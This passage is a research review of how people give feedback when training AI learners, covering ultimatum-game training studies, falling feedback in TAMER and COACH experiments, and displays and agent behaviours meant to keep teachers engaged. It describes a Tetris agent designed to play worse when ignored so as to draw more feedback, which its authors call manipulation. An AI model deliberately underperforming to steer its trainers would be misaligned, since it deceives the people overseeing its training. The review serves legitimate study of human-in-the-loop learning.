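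*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) extended this to five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. Participants again held out for fairer offers when they thought they were training an AI, whether or not they could benefit. The researchers then invited them back to play again and told them their choices would not be used for training. Those who had trained an AI before still held out for fairer offers.

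### Strategy or norm

A strategic teacher rejects a low offer because she expects the rejection's effect on the AI to be worth more than the money she gives up. Someone who follows a norm rejects it because she thinks unfair offers should be rejected, and the norm may feel more important to her when she knows an AI is learning from her.

The first experiment fits both explanations. Rejecting every unfair offer would reduce a person's bonus by about 5 cents on average, if each amount came up equally often. The bonus rose to 15% in the follow-up session, so if that person's rejections had taught the AI to offer $5 instead of $2, a round with that AI would pay them 45 cents more. Kool's explanation, in WashU's *TRIADS-funded group studies how AI changes human behavior*, is that people realised it was worth giving up a little now to "cash in" next time.

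Even so, she would have had to guess how the AI learned, because the researchers did not tell her. An AI designed to maximize its own earnings would learn from her rejections that low offers fail, but one designed to minimize hers would learn that low offers work very well, since she gets nothing when she rejects them.

People taught an AI even when only others would meet it, which selfish strategy does not explain. They may have been acting strategically on those people's behalf, or, as Treiman and colleagues suggest, they may have hoped that others would do the same for them. But in another version that WashU describes, the researchers told participants that nobody in the study would meet the trained AI, and the results were much the same even though teaching it had no value to anyone taking part.

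The persistence after training is also hard to explain as strategy, because participants could no longer teach the AI anything by rejecting an offer. Treiman and colleagues interpret it as a habit. Part of the effect in the 2023 experiments could have a simpler explanation, that people behave better when they feel watched. Only the training groups saw the webcam, so a control group that saw it without training an AI would have helped to separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of training.

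In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tested this more directly by having people train an AI to act as the responder. In a follow-up session, the AI would answer proposals from either the participants themselves or other people. Suppose a participant who will later make proposals to the AI is offered $2. Accepting earns her more than rejecting both now and later, because she gets the $2 and also teaches the AI to accept $2, so she can later offer it $2 and keep $8.

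Across three experiments, people still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that they relied more on intuition than on calculation. The rejections are good evidence that people were not teaching for profit, but someone could also decide deliberately that an AI ought to stand up to unfair proposers. People who are not training an AI reject low offers too, so the rejections alone do not show that training made people stricter in this version of the game.

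*Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) found that people did consider how an algorithm they trained might affect them. Participants made 30 choices about how to divide points between themselves and a partner. An algorithm learned from these choices and made a 31st on their behalf. They were no more generous when told that the algorithm would also decide for a future pair of participants, or when they also received a payment that depended on how that pair fared. They became more generous only when their role in the future payment was also uncertain, so that they might end up on the losing side.

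Different comparison groups may explain why this result seems to contradict that of Treiman and colleagues, whose participants taught fairness for other people's benefit. Everyone in the experiment by Klockmann and colleagues trained an algorithm, including the comparison group, while Treiman's controls trained nothing. Knowing that a machine is learning may be enough to change what people do, and the number of other people the machine will affect may add little. The change among Klockmann's participants was also larger than the effect on their expected payments could explain, so it was not a simple calculation.

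The results are more consistent with norms and habits than with careful strategy. But Treiman and colleagues did not ask participants about their motives, and Kool says in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all: "They could just be taking the easy way out." The stakes were also low. In other studies, people accepted more unfair offers when more money was involved, so people who follow a norm when it costs them 15 cents may not follow it when it costs $150.

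People may also have norms or aims that the designer does not share. Treiman and colleagues give the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it racist and sexist language, and it was offline within 16 hours.

Teaching an AI to be fair can mislead it if it takes the feedback literally. Suppose a woman would normally accept an offer of $3 but rejects it while training an AI. A literal learner concludes that $3 is too little for her. If the AI is used to make offers, it will make fairer ones, as she wanted. But if it is used to predict which offers people accept, it will be wrong about people like her who have never trained an AI. A pedagogic learner could correct for this by discounting rejections, but it would then misjudge people who would have refused $3 anyway. If the woman keeps rejecting $3 after the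 training ends, the literal reading becomes accurate for her.

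## Why people give less feedback as training goes on

People who teach by pressing keys tend to stop giving feedback while the learner still has things to learn, whereas Treiman and colleagues' participants kept rejecting low offers after training had ended.

The largest study to show this took place at the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam. In *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) had 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 spend up to 15 minutes training a TAMER learner to play a version of Super Mario, and analysed the data from 498 of them. They counted how many time steps in each block of 200 received feedback. In all four versions of the experiment, this number rose at first and then "decreased dramatically".

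Li and colleagues cite earlier TAMER studies in which people also gave a lot of feedback early on and very little later. Cobot's most devoted users gave less feedback over time too, and most of Knox and Stone's first Tetris teachers had stopped giving feedback by the fifth game. Sophie's teachers, by contrast, gave more feedback per action as the first three quarters of training went on.

Part of the drop in feedback at the museum may come from people who had stopped teaching. Visitors could leave early or press the space bar to freeze what Mario had learned and watch him play. If ten teachers each give feedback on 50 steps per block and five leave, the average over all ten drops to 25, even though the other five give as much feedback as before.

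### Four explanations

People do not always give less feedback just because the learner improves. Suppose a learner gets 50 of its first 100 moves right and later gets 95 of 100 right. A teacher who punishes 80% of mistakes and ignores everything else goes from 40 key presses to 4. A teacher who rewards 80% of correct moves and ignores mistakes goes from 40 to 76, and one who does both stays at 80. In Loftin and colleagues' dog-training studies, hardly anyone taught by punishment alone. So for most teachers, feedback falls only if something besides the number of mistakes changes.

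One possibility is that the teacher compares each action with how the learner usually behaves, so that a correct move earns less praise once it is routine. She may also be tired or bored. She may have decided that the learner can't improve. Or she may have changed her habits, and now speaks up only when something goes wrong. These explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | When feedback falls | If old mistakes return | If the learner makes a new kind of good move |
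|---|---|---|---|
| The learner has improved | As each action becomes routine | Criticism returns | Praise |
| The teacher is tired or bored | With time, however well the learner does | Little change | Little change |
| The teacher has given up | While the learner is still doing badly | Little change | Feedback may resume |
| The teacher keeps feedback for errors | Once she thinks the learner knows the task | Criticism returns | Silence |

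A teacher can be both satisfied and bored. MacGlashan and colleagues considered a decline in feedback weak evidence that people judge a learner against its current behaviour, because tiredness would also explain it. They therefore tested whether people would punish a step that others had praised.

### When the learner slips

The most useful of these tests happened by accident, when old mistakes returned in the Minecraft experiments with Deep COACH. Late in training, the learner that patrolled the edge of the room sometimes forgot its route and cut across the middle. Arumugam and colleagues report that feedback increased to correct these lapses, then almost stopped once the learner patrolled properly again.

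Teachers who were worn out or had given up would probably have ignored the agent's lapses. These two were still watching, and had stopped giving feedback because they had nothing to correct. But both were among the researchers, and they knew that the algorithm did not need continued praise. Museum visitors might not have resumed giving feedback so readily.

The rise in feedback does not show whether the teachers were comparing actions with the learner's usual behaviour or correcting errors. Arumugam and colleagues call the decline policy-dependent, but in the other Minecraft task, where the learner had to walk to a gold block, the vast majority of the feedback was criticism of early mistakes. A teacher who always punishes mistakes and rarely praises would produce the same decline without changing her standard. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to look at praise for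 a good move that the learner discovers late.

The Mario study complicates the idea that people give less feedback because the learner has mastered the task. Li and colleagues saved each learner's policy every 200 steps and tested it later. Scores rose quickly and then fell, which they attributed to people changing what they taught. Running to the right is easy to teach and finishes the level, which is worth 100 points. People later moved on to harder behaviour, such as picking up a mushroom, which earns no points. To teach that, they first had to get Mario to stop running right.

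A drop in feedback doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher has finished teaching. The change to a harder lesson is also some evidence against boredom, since a bored visitor could have left. But a harder lesson should need more feedback, and the visitors as a group gave less, perhaps because some became discouraged.

### Giving up on a learner

There is some evidence from Tetris that people give less feedback when they are discouraged. In one experiment in *How humans teach agents*, Knox and colleagues tested 79 agents after 720 time steps of training. Of these, 23 cleared no more than one line per game and 47 cleared more than 100, with few in between. Teachers whose agents regularly cleared more than 10 lines generally gave feedback more often than the full group.

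If people gave less feedback because their agents were succeeding, one might expect teachers whose agents played well to give less than those whose agents played badly. Teachers whose agents played very badly may have given little feedback because they had given up, but the lack of feedback could also have caused the bad play, since it left the agents with little to learn from.

A teacher can also give up on a learner that is in fact improving. Suppose a robot always takes the more probable of two actions, and her feedback raises the probability of the right one from 20% to 45%. The robot has learned a lot but still makes the same mistake every time. A few more key presses would raise the probability past 50% and change the robot's action, but she may stop before then. Arumugam and colleagues designed Deep COACH to respond visibly to a few key presses because they expected a teacher who saw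 no effect to become frustrated and quit. They did not measure how often this happens.

The timing of a robot's learning also matters. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) compares when robots learned with when their teachers could see them learning, across 20 published studies. Some robots update at every step, some after each attempt, and some only after the whole session. A robot that updates only after the session shows no improvement while the person is teaching it, so it looks unteachable.

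People can also make the opposite mistake and think a robot is learning when it isn't. In three of the studies, the robots followed a script, but their gaze and quick reactions made them seem to adapt. Teachers exaggerated their movements and adjusted their timing to help. Dallas and colleagues conclude that people judge learning mainly from behaviour they can see. Their review is preliminary and does not measure how feedback changes over a session, but it suggests that a teacher's persistence may depend on how teachable the robot looks, which can be quite different from how much it is learning.

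### Teaching a player or judging a recording

Knox and colleagues also tested whether teachers give less feedback because they think they have finished teaching. Some of the researchers expected people to *satisfice*, that is, to settle for a learner that played reasonably well and then give much less feedback. If so, people who did not know they were teaching might train better players, because they would have no reason to stop.

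In this critique experiment, students at the University of Texas at Austin watched a TAMER agent play Tetris and pressed one key for good moves and another for bad ones. Repeated presses made the feedback stronger, up to 4 in either direction. The researchers told 27 students that the agent was learning from them and the other 30 that they were critiquing a recording. The agent actually learned from both groups.

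The researchers compared the groups over nine periods of 80 time steps each. After each period, they froze a copy of every player and had it play 20 games. They found no significant difference in how often the two groups gave feedback or in how well their players did, and no sign that the groups became more different over time.

A lack of significance can just mean that a study was too small, so Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The factor in favour of "no difference" was 4.67 for the frequency of feedback and 4.28 for the final quality of play. If a difference and no difference were considered equally likely beforehand, these factors raise the probability of no difference to about 82% and 81%. This is fairly good evidence, but it would have been weaker if the researchers had assumed that any difference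 would be smaller.

Students who thought they were judging a recording had no teaching to finish or give up on. If people gave less feedback mainly because they thought the agent had learned enough or would never learn, the students who knew they were teaching should have stopped sooner. The result also does not fit the rule that a teacher presses a key only when the expected gain is worth the effort, because the students who thought they were judging a recording had nothing to gain from any key press.

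The experiment is not evidence against the other explanations, because a critic, like a teacher, can get bored, decide that routine good moves aren't worth mentioning, or save her comments for blunders.

The instructions may also have hidden some satisficing. They told students which key to press if the player had made a good or a bad move, which sounds like a request to rate every move. Both groups gave feedback very often. For their next experiment, Knox and colleagues changed the wording to "If you feel it is necessary", and people who knew they were teaching then gave less feedback. The two groups might have differed if this experiment had used that wording.

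Designers do not seem to need to deceive teachers to keep them working. Knox and colleagues point out that the quality of play may have been similar because the students' beliefs hardly affected their feedback, or because TAMER learned equally well from feedback that differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

### Asking instead of waiting

A system can avoid going without feedback by asking for it at regular intervals. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) examined how these regular requests affect people's answers. It first reviewed 20 studies of people and robots working together. Eight of these measured how much feedback people gave, two measured whether it was correct, and only one looked at its timing.

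In their own experiment, people wore virtual-reality headsets and sorted crates in a simulated workshop while a humanoid robot carried crates back and forth. They rated the robot with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" For 21 people, the question appeared after every third crate the robot took to the conveyor belt. The other 23 opened it themselves whenever they wanted. Sessions lasted up to 15 minutes, and afterwards everyone filled in questionnaires on how safe they had felt and how demanding the work had been.

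| | Requested by the system | Volunteered by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings per person | 9.22 | 5.24 |
| Share of thumbs-up | 93% | 78% |
| Change in the odds of a thumbs-up per unit of perceived safety | × 1.07 | × 2.9 |

The last row comes from the published model, which measures perceived safety on a standardised scale. When the system asked for a rating, people who had felt unsafe gave nearly as many thumbs-up as those who had felt safe. When people chose when to rate, their ratings matched how safe they had felt much more closely. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

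Coroiu and colleagues suggest that people formed a bad impression when the robot came too close, but were asked the question later, when nothing was wrong. They were also asked just after the robot had completed a delivery, which may have put them in a generous mood. The robot always stopped before a collision, so its distance was in a sense always "sufficient".

The evidence on physical danger is weaker. Coroiu and colleagues say that volunteered ratings were more sensitive to safety violations, but their estimates suggest slightly the opposite. A closer approach to the person made a thumbs-up a little less likely when the system asked for ratings, and made almost no difference when people volunteered them. Both effects could be due to chance.

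The two groups found the work about equally demanding and spent about the same time on each rating. Coroiu and colleagues conclude that asking for feedback brings in more data at no extra effort. But the group that was asked gave 76% more ratings, so it must have spent roughly 76% more time on rating in total. People would hardly notice this in a 15-minute session, but they might over a working day.

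The researchers also excluded four people who gave no feedback. A robot that relied on volunteered ratings would have learned nothing from people like them. The robot in the experiment did not learn from anyone, so the results show how closely the ratings matched people's feelings, but not which kind of rating would have trained it better.

When a teacher stops giving feedback, an agent could also read her face, which takes no effort on her part. Li and colleagues recorded their museum visitors' faces because people may tire of pressing keys but still smile and frown. Their software guessed from a two-second clip whether a key press was positive or negative, and was right 66% to 78% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment. However, every clip came from around a key press, so the study does not show what can be learned from a teacher's face after she stops pressing keys, when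 the information would be most useful.

### When silence counts as zero

A drop in feedback does the most damage when software records every silence as a reward of zero. Suppose a learner estimates the reward for each action and moves that estimate a fifth of the way towards the latest feedback. After many rewards of 1, its estimate for turning left is almost 1. Its estimate for going straight is 0.2, because the teacher encouraged that a little early on. The learner now turns left every time, and the satisfied teacher gives no feedback. The estimate for left falls to about 0.8, then 0.64, and after eight silent turns it is 0.17. The learner then starts going straight, although the teacher wanted it to keep turning left.

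This happens only if the alternative has a positive estimate. If the teacher had punished going straight until its estimate was −0.5, the estimate for left would sink towards 0 but stay above −0.5. A decline in feedback is therefore most dangerous when the teacher has taught mainly by praise, as most people do.

The simplest remedy is for the agent to learn only when the teacher gives feedback. Li and colleagues' version of TAMER stopped learning until the next key press, and the original COACH works the same way. This preserves what the agent has mastered, but also its remaining mistakes, so if the teacher gives up, the agent stops improving.

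Deep COACH, by contrast, keeps learning from stored feedback when the teacher gives none, and it picks examples at random without favoring recent ones. If a teacher presses a key 80 times early in training and 10 times later, 89% of the stored examples reflect her early standard.

*Recency weighting*, which gives recent feedback more influence, can help when a teacher's standard changes. Suppose a teacher has praised an action 20 times and now wants to discourage it. If each new rating moves the estimate a fifth of the way toward that rating, as in the example above, four punishments of −1 make the estimate negative. With a plain average of all the ratings, it would take 21.

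But if silence counts as zero, recency weighting makes the problem worse. After 20 rewards, a plain average would take more than 80 silent turns to fall below 0.2, while the recency-weighted estimate takes eight. A designer who wants the learner to follow the teacher's latest standard should therefore weight recent ratings more heavily and leave silences out. Even then, the estimate depends heavily on a few recent key presses, so an accidental one can do more harm than it would in a plain average.

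Software can also give recent steps more weight when measuring how often the teacher responds. Knox and colleagues calculated this frequency by giving each step a fifth of the weight of the step after it. If a teacher who has responded to every step misses one, the frequency drops from 1 to 0.2, and after a second miss it is 0.04. If each step had 0.95 times the weight of the next instead, the frequency would take 14 missed steps to fall below one half. The lower weight makes a change show up at once, but it also makes the frequency drop too sharply when a teacher looks away for a moment.

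The learner could use a measure like this to detect that silence has become normal for this teacher and now provides little information about any one action. The measure cannot show why she is silent, because a satisfied teacher, a tired one and one who has given up can all have a frequency of 0.04. To infer the reason, the learner needs other evidence, such as whether it was doing well when the feedback stopped.

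More feedback is not always better. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022), in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, studied learners that controlled robot arms and found no single ideal frequency. Their results suggest that the frequency should change as the learner becomes more skilled. *Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (2019) varied how often a learner received advice and how often the advice was good. Good advice made a large difference, while more frequent advice added little. When much of the advice was bad, more frequent advice slightly reduced the learner's reward. A tired teacher may therefore do less harm by stopping than by continuing to press keys without paying attention.

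## How the learner's behaviour and displays change the teacher

When a teacher stops giving feedback, the designer can interpret her silence, but can also have the learner do or display something that prompts her to start again. In experiments where teachers gave feedback by pressing keys, some displays led to many more key presses, but nobody has clearly shown that the learner did better as a result.

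### An agent that plays worse when ignored

Knox and colleagues found that people give much the same feedback whether they think they are teaching an agent or judging a recording. In their next experiment, the Tetris agent responded to a drop in feedback by playing worse. They expected this to prompt more feedback, which would give the agent more to learn from and eventually improve its play.

Nineteen people taught an agent that always made the move with the highest predicted reward. Another 30 taught a *reactive* agent, which ranked its possible moves and chose at random among five of them, ranging from the best to the worst. The less feedback it had recently received, the more likely it was to choose a bad move. Its measure of recent feedback depended mostly on the last few moves, so even a short pause in feedback could make it play badly.

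Another 30 people taught a *yoked* agent, which misbehaved in the same way but in response to the recorded feedback of someone in the reactive group, not its own teacher's silence. If the reactive agents got more feedback than the yoked ones, that would show that the timing of the bad moves mattered, not just their number.

In the full sample, the frequency of feedback did not differ significantly between the groups. The misbehaving agents learned less. Knox and colleagues tested frozen copies of all the agents with the deliberate bad moves switched off, and the well-behaved agents still cleared significantly more lines than the reactive ones (p = 0.015) and the yoked ones (p = 0.024).

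Knox and colleagues then looked only at teachers whose agents regularly cleared more than 10 lines, because a deliberate bad move is hard to notice in an agent that already plays badly. Among these teachers, those with reactive agents gave feedback more often than those with well-behaved agents, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). This comparison includes 16 of the 19 teachers with well-behaved agents but only 10 of the 30 with reactive ones, partly because the researchers dropped a teacher if her counterpart in the yoked group had failed. People who succeeded with a misbehaving agent may simply have been more attentive from the start.

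Knox and colleagues nevertheless report in their introduction that having the agent make bad moves when feedback dropped led teachers to give feedback more often overall. Li, Hung and colleagues later repeated the claim in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*.

The misbehaving agents may have learned less because feedback on terrible moves helped them tell terrible from mediocre, when they needed to tell good from best. Each agent's model of its teacher was also quite simple, so fitting it to bad moves could have made it less accurate about good ones. Or the teachers may have become frustrated and given worse feedback. To find out, Knox and colleagues suggest keeping each agent's moves but replacing the teachers' ratings with those of one fixed program. If the misbehaving agents still learned less, the moves would be the cause.

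Researchers normally divide a learner's actions into *exploitation*, taking the action that looks best, and *exploration*, trying another in case it is better. The reactive agent's bad moves in this experiment were a third kind, chosen for their effect on the teacher.

### Bar charts and rankings

A less intrusive approach is to show the teacher more about the agent's play without changing it. In *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues put a bar chart above the Tetris board. They analysed data from 51 people, who could train their agents online as often as they liked for a week.

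For 16 of them, the chart showed how many lines the agent had cleared in each game. For 19 others, it showed the agent's uncertainty about each move, and the remaining 16 saw no chart. The software measured uncertainty by comparing the current board with the three most similar boards that had already received feedback:

uncertainty = 0.55 × (distance to the nearest) + 0.30 × (distance to the second) + 0.15 × (distance to the third)

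Suppose these distances are 10, 20 and 40. The uncertainty is then 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. If the teacher now presses either key, even the wrong one, the current board joins the list at a distance of 0. The three distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty falls to 6.

| | No chart | Uncertainty chart | Performance chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent training | – | 128% more | 220% more |
| Pieces the agent placed | – | 274% more | 565% more |
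| Key presses | – | 390% more | 165% more |
| Lines per game after training | 926.5 | 645.1 | 1,241.8 |

Both charts kept people teaching for longer and significantly increased the number of key presses. Compared with people who had no chart, those with the performance chart pressed less than half as often per piece but taught for much longer, while those with the uncertainty chart pressed about 30% more often per piece. These rates are the average number of presses divided by the average number of pieces.

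The evidence in the last row is weaker. Li and colleagues conclude that the performance chart improved learning and the uncertainty chart harmed it. But neither group's score differed significantly from that of the group without a chart (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24), so both effects could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues suspect that the uncertainty chart distracted people, who pressed keys to shrink the bar even when they had no opinion about the move. In support of this, people who saw the chart gave feedback on a wider range of boards, including many with the pieces piled up in the middle. Within this group, people whose feedback was more focused trained better agents.

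The researchers also simulated the distraction by taking the feedback of people who had seen no chart and adding random praise or punishment to a quarter of the boards that had received no feedback. Agents trained on the altered feedback had about the same final score and average uncertainty as the agents trained by the uncertainty group. After the first 400 moves, however, uncertainty was lower with the real teachers than in the simulation. Distraction is therefore a plausible explanation, but other kinds of unhelpful feedback might produce the same scores.

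Li and colleagues connect this to the management saying "you get what you measure". The uncertainty bar measured where people had given feedback, and they spread their feedback around. A bar that fell only when the agent got better at choosing between its top few moves might have led them to give more useful feedback, but the study didn't test one.

The science museum experiment with Super Mario tested whether competition helps. *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward* (Li, Hung and Whiteson, 2015) reports that the 561 visitors (209 adults and 352 children) often came as families or groups of friends who trained their agents in the same room at the same time. All of them could see their own agent's past and current performance, and some could also see the scores and ranks of the others in their group.

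Visitors who saw the rankings gave slightly more feedback than those who did not (p = 0.05, effect size r = 0.10). Among visitors also asked to use facial expressions, the difference was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Agents trained with rankings scored a little higher in both comparisons, but neither difference was close to significant (p = 0.30 and p = 0.21).

Li and colleagues present this as large-scale support for their earlier findings about informing the teacher. It can't support the findings about the performance chart, because every visitor had one, so there was no comparison group without it. The result on competition is more useful than the Tetris one because of the study's size. With over 500 visitors, the study would probably have detected a large benefit to learning, so if rankings help agents to learn in this setting, they probably don't help much.

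### What kind of learner do people teach best?

How a teacher responds to what she sees also depends on how she thinks the learner works. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* by comparing people with an ideal teacher. In *machine teaching*, a computer uses a learner's known update rule to work out which lessons will teach the learner a chosen behaviour fastest.

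Their task involved a virtual dog on a row of four tiles with a door at the right-hand end. The dog had to learn to walk right from every tile, but it started on the tile next to the door and returned there each time it went through. A teacher who only rewarded it for going through the door would never see it on the other three tiles. To teach the whole behaviour, she first had to get the dog to move away from the door, by punishing moves to the right or rewarding moves to the left, and then reverse her feedback.

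Four of the six types of dog used Q-learning, which keeps an estimate for each move on each tile and updates it like this:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + γ × best estimate on the next tile)

The learning rate α was 0.9, so the latest feedback nearly replaced all earlier feedback. Suppose the dog is myopic (γ = 0) and the teacher gives it −1 for stepping through the door. The dog's estimate of that step's value drops from 0 to −0.9, and it turns left. When it comes back, a +1 for the same step raises the estimate to 0.1 × (−0.9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

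With γ = 0.9, the effect of feedback is much harder to predict. If the dog steps left onto a tile whose best estimate is already 2, and the teacher gives the maximum punishment of −1, the dog's estimate of that step's value still rises from 0 to 0.9 × (−1 + 0.9 × 2) = 0.72.

The other two types were action-signalling learners, which treat feedback as evidence about which move is right. Chuang and colleagues show that the version Ho and colleagues used amounts to adding up all the feedback for each move. The second version averaged it instead.

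An ideal teacher needs 11 steps on average for any of these learners. This is provable because a dog's behaviour depends only on the ranking of its moves, and a teacher who knows the update rule and can give a reward of any size can always give a move the rank she wants.

The researchers asked 791 people to each teach three dogs of one type, with at most 40 steps per dog. Everyone could see the dog's current estimates. Half could also preview how these would change as they moved the feedback slider, before committing to a value.

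| Learner | Success with preview | Success without preview |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 51.3% | 47.4% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | 47.1% | 46.5% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 36.9% | 35.2% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 21.9% | 24.6% |
| Sum of all feedback | 30.1% | 33.3% |
| Average of all feedback | 26.7% | 26.3% |

People did best with the myopic dog, which fits the earlier experiments with Kermitbot. The preview had no significant effect on success, though successful teachers who had it needed slightly fewer steps. Having the preview seems to have mattered less than having a learner whose response was easy to predict.

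The poor results with the last two types are more surprising, since people had taught action-signalling dogs well in Ho and colleagues' garden. Both types ignore future reward, so being myopic is not enough to make a learner easy to teach here. This task probably differs because it requires the teacher to contradict her earlier feedback. A learner that treats every rating as lasting evidence about what she wants will keep counting her early punishments as evidence against the correct move, while a learner with a high learning rate soon forgets them.

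Chuang and colleagues conclude that people assume a predictable, short-sighted learner when they teach. But a teacher's mistakes are also easier to correct with such a learner. The ideal teacher drives the dog left with the smallest punishments that work, so that their effects are easy to undo. A person who punishes at full strength can recover quickly only if the dog forgets. People might therefore do best with a predictable, short-sighted dog whatever they assume about it.

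Successful teachers took 21 to 25 steps on average, roughly twice the ideal teacher's average of 11. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the ideal teacher's average includes its lucky runs, while Chuang and colleagues excluded 203 of the 2,247 dogs because these had learned in fewer steps than the ideal teacher needs, which the researchers attributed to luck.

A further test showed that the order of people's feedback mattered. The researchers shuffled each person's ratings of a given move on a given tile, then used them to train 1,000 simulated dogs. None of the dogs learned the task from any participant's shuffled ratings. People were evidently changing their ratings of the same move as training went on, although this task largely required them to.

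### What observers see in a learning robot

Chuang and colleagues inferred people's assumptions from their success, whereas Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked people directly in *Can You See How I Learn?* In their main study, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot cleaned a room without breaking vases, and the other was an arm that pushed a box of medication across a table. After each video, people estimated how much the robot had learned and described what they thought was happening.

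The teachers thought the cleaning robot learned faster at first and the arm learned faster later, which matched the robots' actual learning curves.

Their explanations were more mixed. Many people correctly described trial and error but also credited the robots with goals, plans and memories. One thought the cleaning robot had divided the room into quadrants. In an earlier round of nine interviews, somebody said the learner wanted to reach the exit as safely as possible, although its reward had nothing to do with safety. Everybody had read a short introduction to reinforcement learning, yet only eight statements explicitly mentioned any kind of machine learning.

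This could lead a teacher to respond wrongly even when she judges the robot's progress correctly. If the robot is moving at random but she thinks it is deliberately exploring the room, she may leave it alone when it needs correcting. The study can't show how often this happens, because none of its participants taught a robot.

The same 34 people also said how they would help each robot learn, and *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analysed their 204 answers. Some people judged the robot against its own past, for example by noting how much its aim had improved, while others judged it against what the task required. This suggests that teachers can use more than one standard, which may be why the ratings in the virtual dog experiments did not fit any single one.

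Many answers did not involve praise or criticism. People wanted to give the robot a map, fit it with a better gripper or a sensor, or take some of the vases out of the room. Others would have left it alone so that it could learn by itself. Asking people how to "help" invites such suggestions, and people with a live robot and two keys might behave differently. Still, a teacher who thinks the robot needs a sensor may see little point in pressing a key, and the software would record only that she gave no feedback.

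### Can teachers tell whether their feedback helped?

A teacher may see the learner improve on the case in front of her and miss that it has become worse elsewhere. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, 280 people corrected an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds of corrections, the system offered a new policy, chosen from a small ready-made set as the best match for the corrections. In the group that had to accept every update, only 65% of updates improved the agent's average score over 18 boards.

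The other groups watched the old and new policies side by side and chose between them. One group saw both policies on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two policies' scores differed most.

When an update had made the agent worse overall, people who saw the board with the greatest difference rejected it 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected rejected it only 42.0% of the time, although the researchers had told everyone that updates could do harm. Seeing the familiar board helped people judge whether the agent had improved on that board, and they rated this display higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent, but it was a worse guide to the agent's overall ability.

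The better display is hard to use in practice. To find the board where the two policies differed most, the software scored both with the true reward function. Outside an experiment, the system doesn't have that function because it is still trying to learn it from the user. A designer could instead pick boards where the two policies act differently, but some of those differences might not matter to the user.

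The learner can also reveal what it has understood during the lesson. *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) studied people who taught a learner to sort objects into bins by demonstrating. When the person picked up an object, the learner indicated which bin it expected them to choose, moving more slowly when it was less confident. This could improve people's idea of what the learner knew, change which examples they showed it, and make the learner more accurate. When a real robot gave the same information by looking at a bin, the effects were stronger if people knew what the look meant. Some people who didn't know thought the robot was only acknowledging them.

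Unlike Li and colleagues' uncertainty bar, this signal shows a specific belief that the teacher can confirm or correct, and she cannot improve it with just any feedback. In simulations, Huang and colleagues also found it useful when the learner lacked a concept the task required. The signal did not help the learner succeed, but it let the teacher see that more examples would be useless.

### Should the person or the algorithm adapt?

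All these displays leave the teacher to decide how to use the information. Another option is to teach her the rule that the algorithm assumes she follows. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did this with people who compared short clips of a vehicle that loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal.

Suppose the vehicle is six moves from the goal. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a total of −1. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal, for a total of −3. People who judge by the total reward in each clip prefer the first, while people who judge by regret, the shortfall from the best possible result, prefer the second. After the first clip, the vehicle is nine moves from the goal and can finish with −1 − 9 + 50 = 40 points. After the second, it can finish with −3 − 3 + 50 = 44, which is the best possible result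 if there are no other coins. An algorithm that assumes people follow one rule when they follow the other will misinterpret such choices.

The training taught people to calculate either regret or total reward and let them practise with corrections. It changed their choices as intended, but did not always improve what the algorithm learned. Training in regret led more often to a reward function that produced near-optimal driving. Training in total reward led to comparatively poor results, even though people had learned the rule. Feedback that fits the algorithm's assumption helps little if that assumption makes the task hard to learn.

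Of the two rules, only total reward carried over to a new game with a spaceship. This complicates the case for the method, because in earlier work that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite, regret described people's untrained choices better than total reward did. People may roughly follow regret when they choose intuitively, but find it too tiring to calculate deliberately while learning a new game.

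Adapting the algorithm has the advantage that the designer does it once for everybody, whereas each new teacher needs training and may forget it. A company can train a few hundred paid raters, but it would struggle to train the millions of people who press a thumbs-up button. However, a learner that suits people's habits may lack valuable abilities. The dog that people taught best had no foresight, and the myopic Kermitbots could not find another way to the water when their usual route was blocked.

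Some problems are also easier to solve by instructing teachers than by improving the algorithm. If silence could mean either approval or disapproval, the designer can tell teachers which the software will assume. But Cederborg and colleagues got less useful labels when they told their Pac-Man teachers that silence would count as approval. So it seems reasonable to ask people to follow a small convention, provided the designer tests it, and to let the algorithm adapt to how they judge.

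### When does asking for feedback become manipulation?

Knox and colleagues call the reactive agent's behaviour a manipulation. They suggest that a teacher who cares how well the agent does may feel punished for not paying attention when it plays badly. They also regard deceiving teachers to improve training as ethically questionable.

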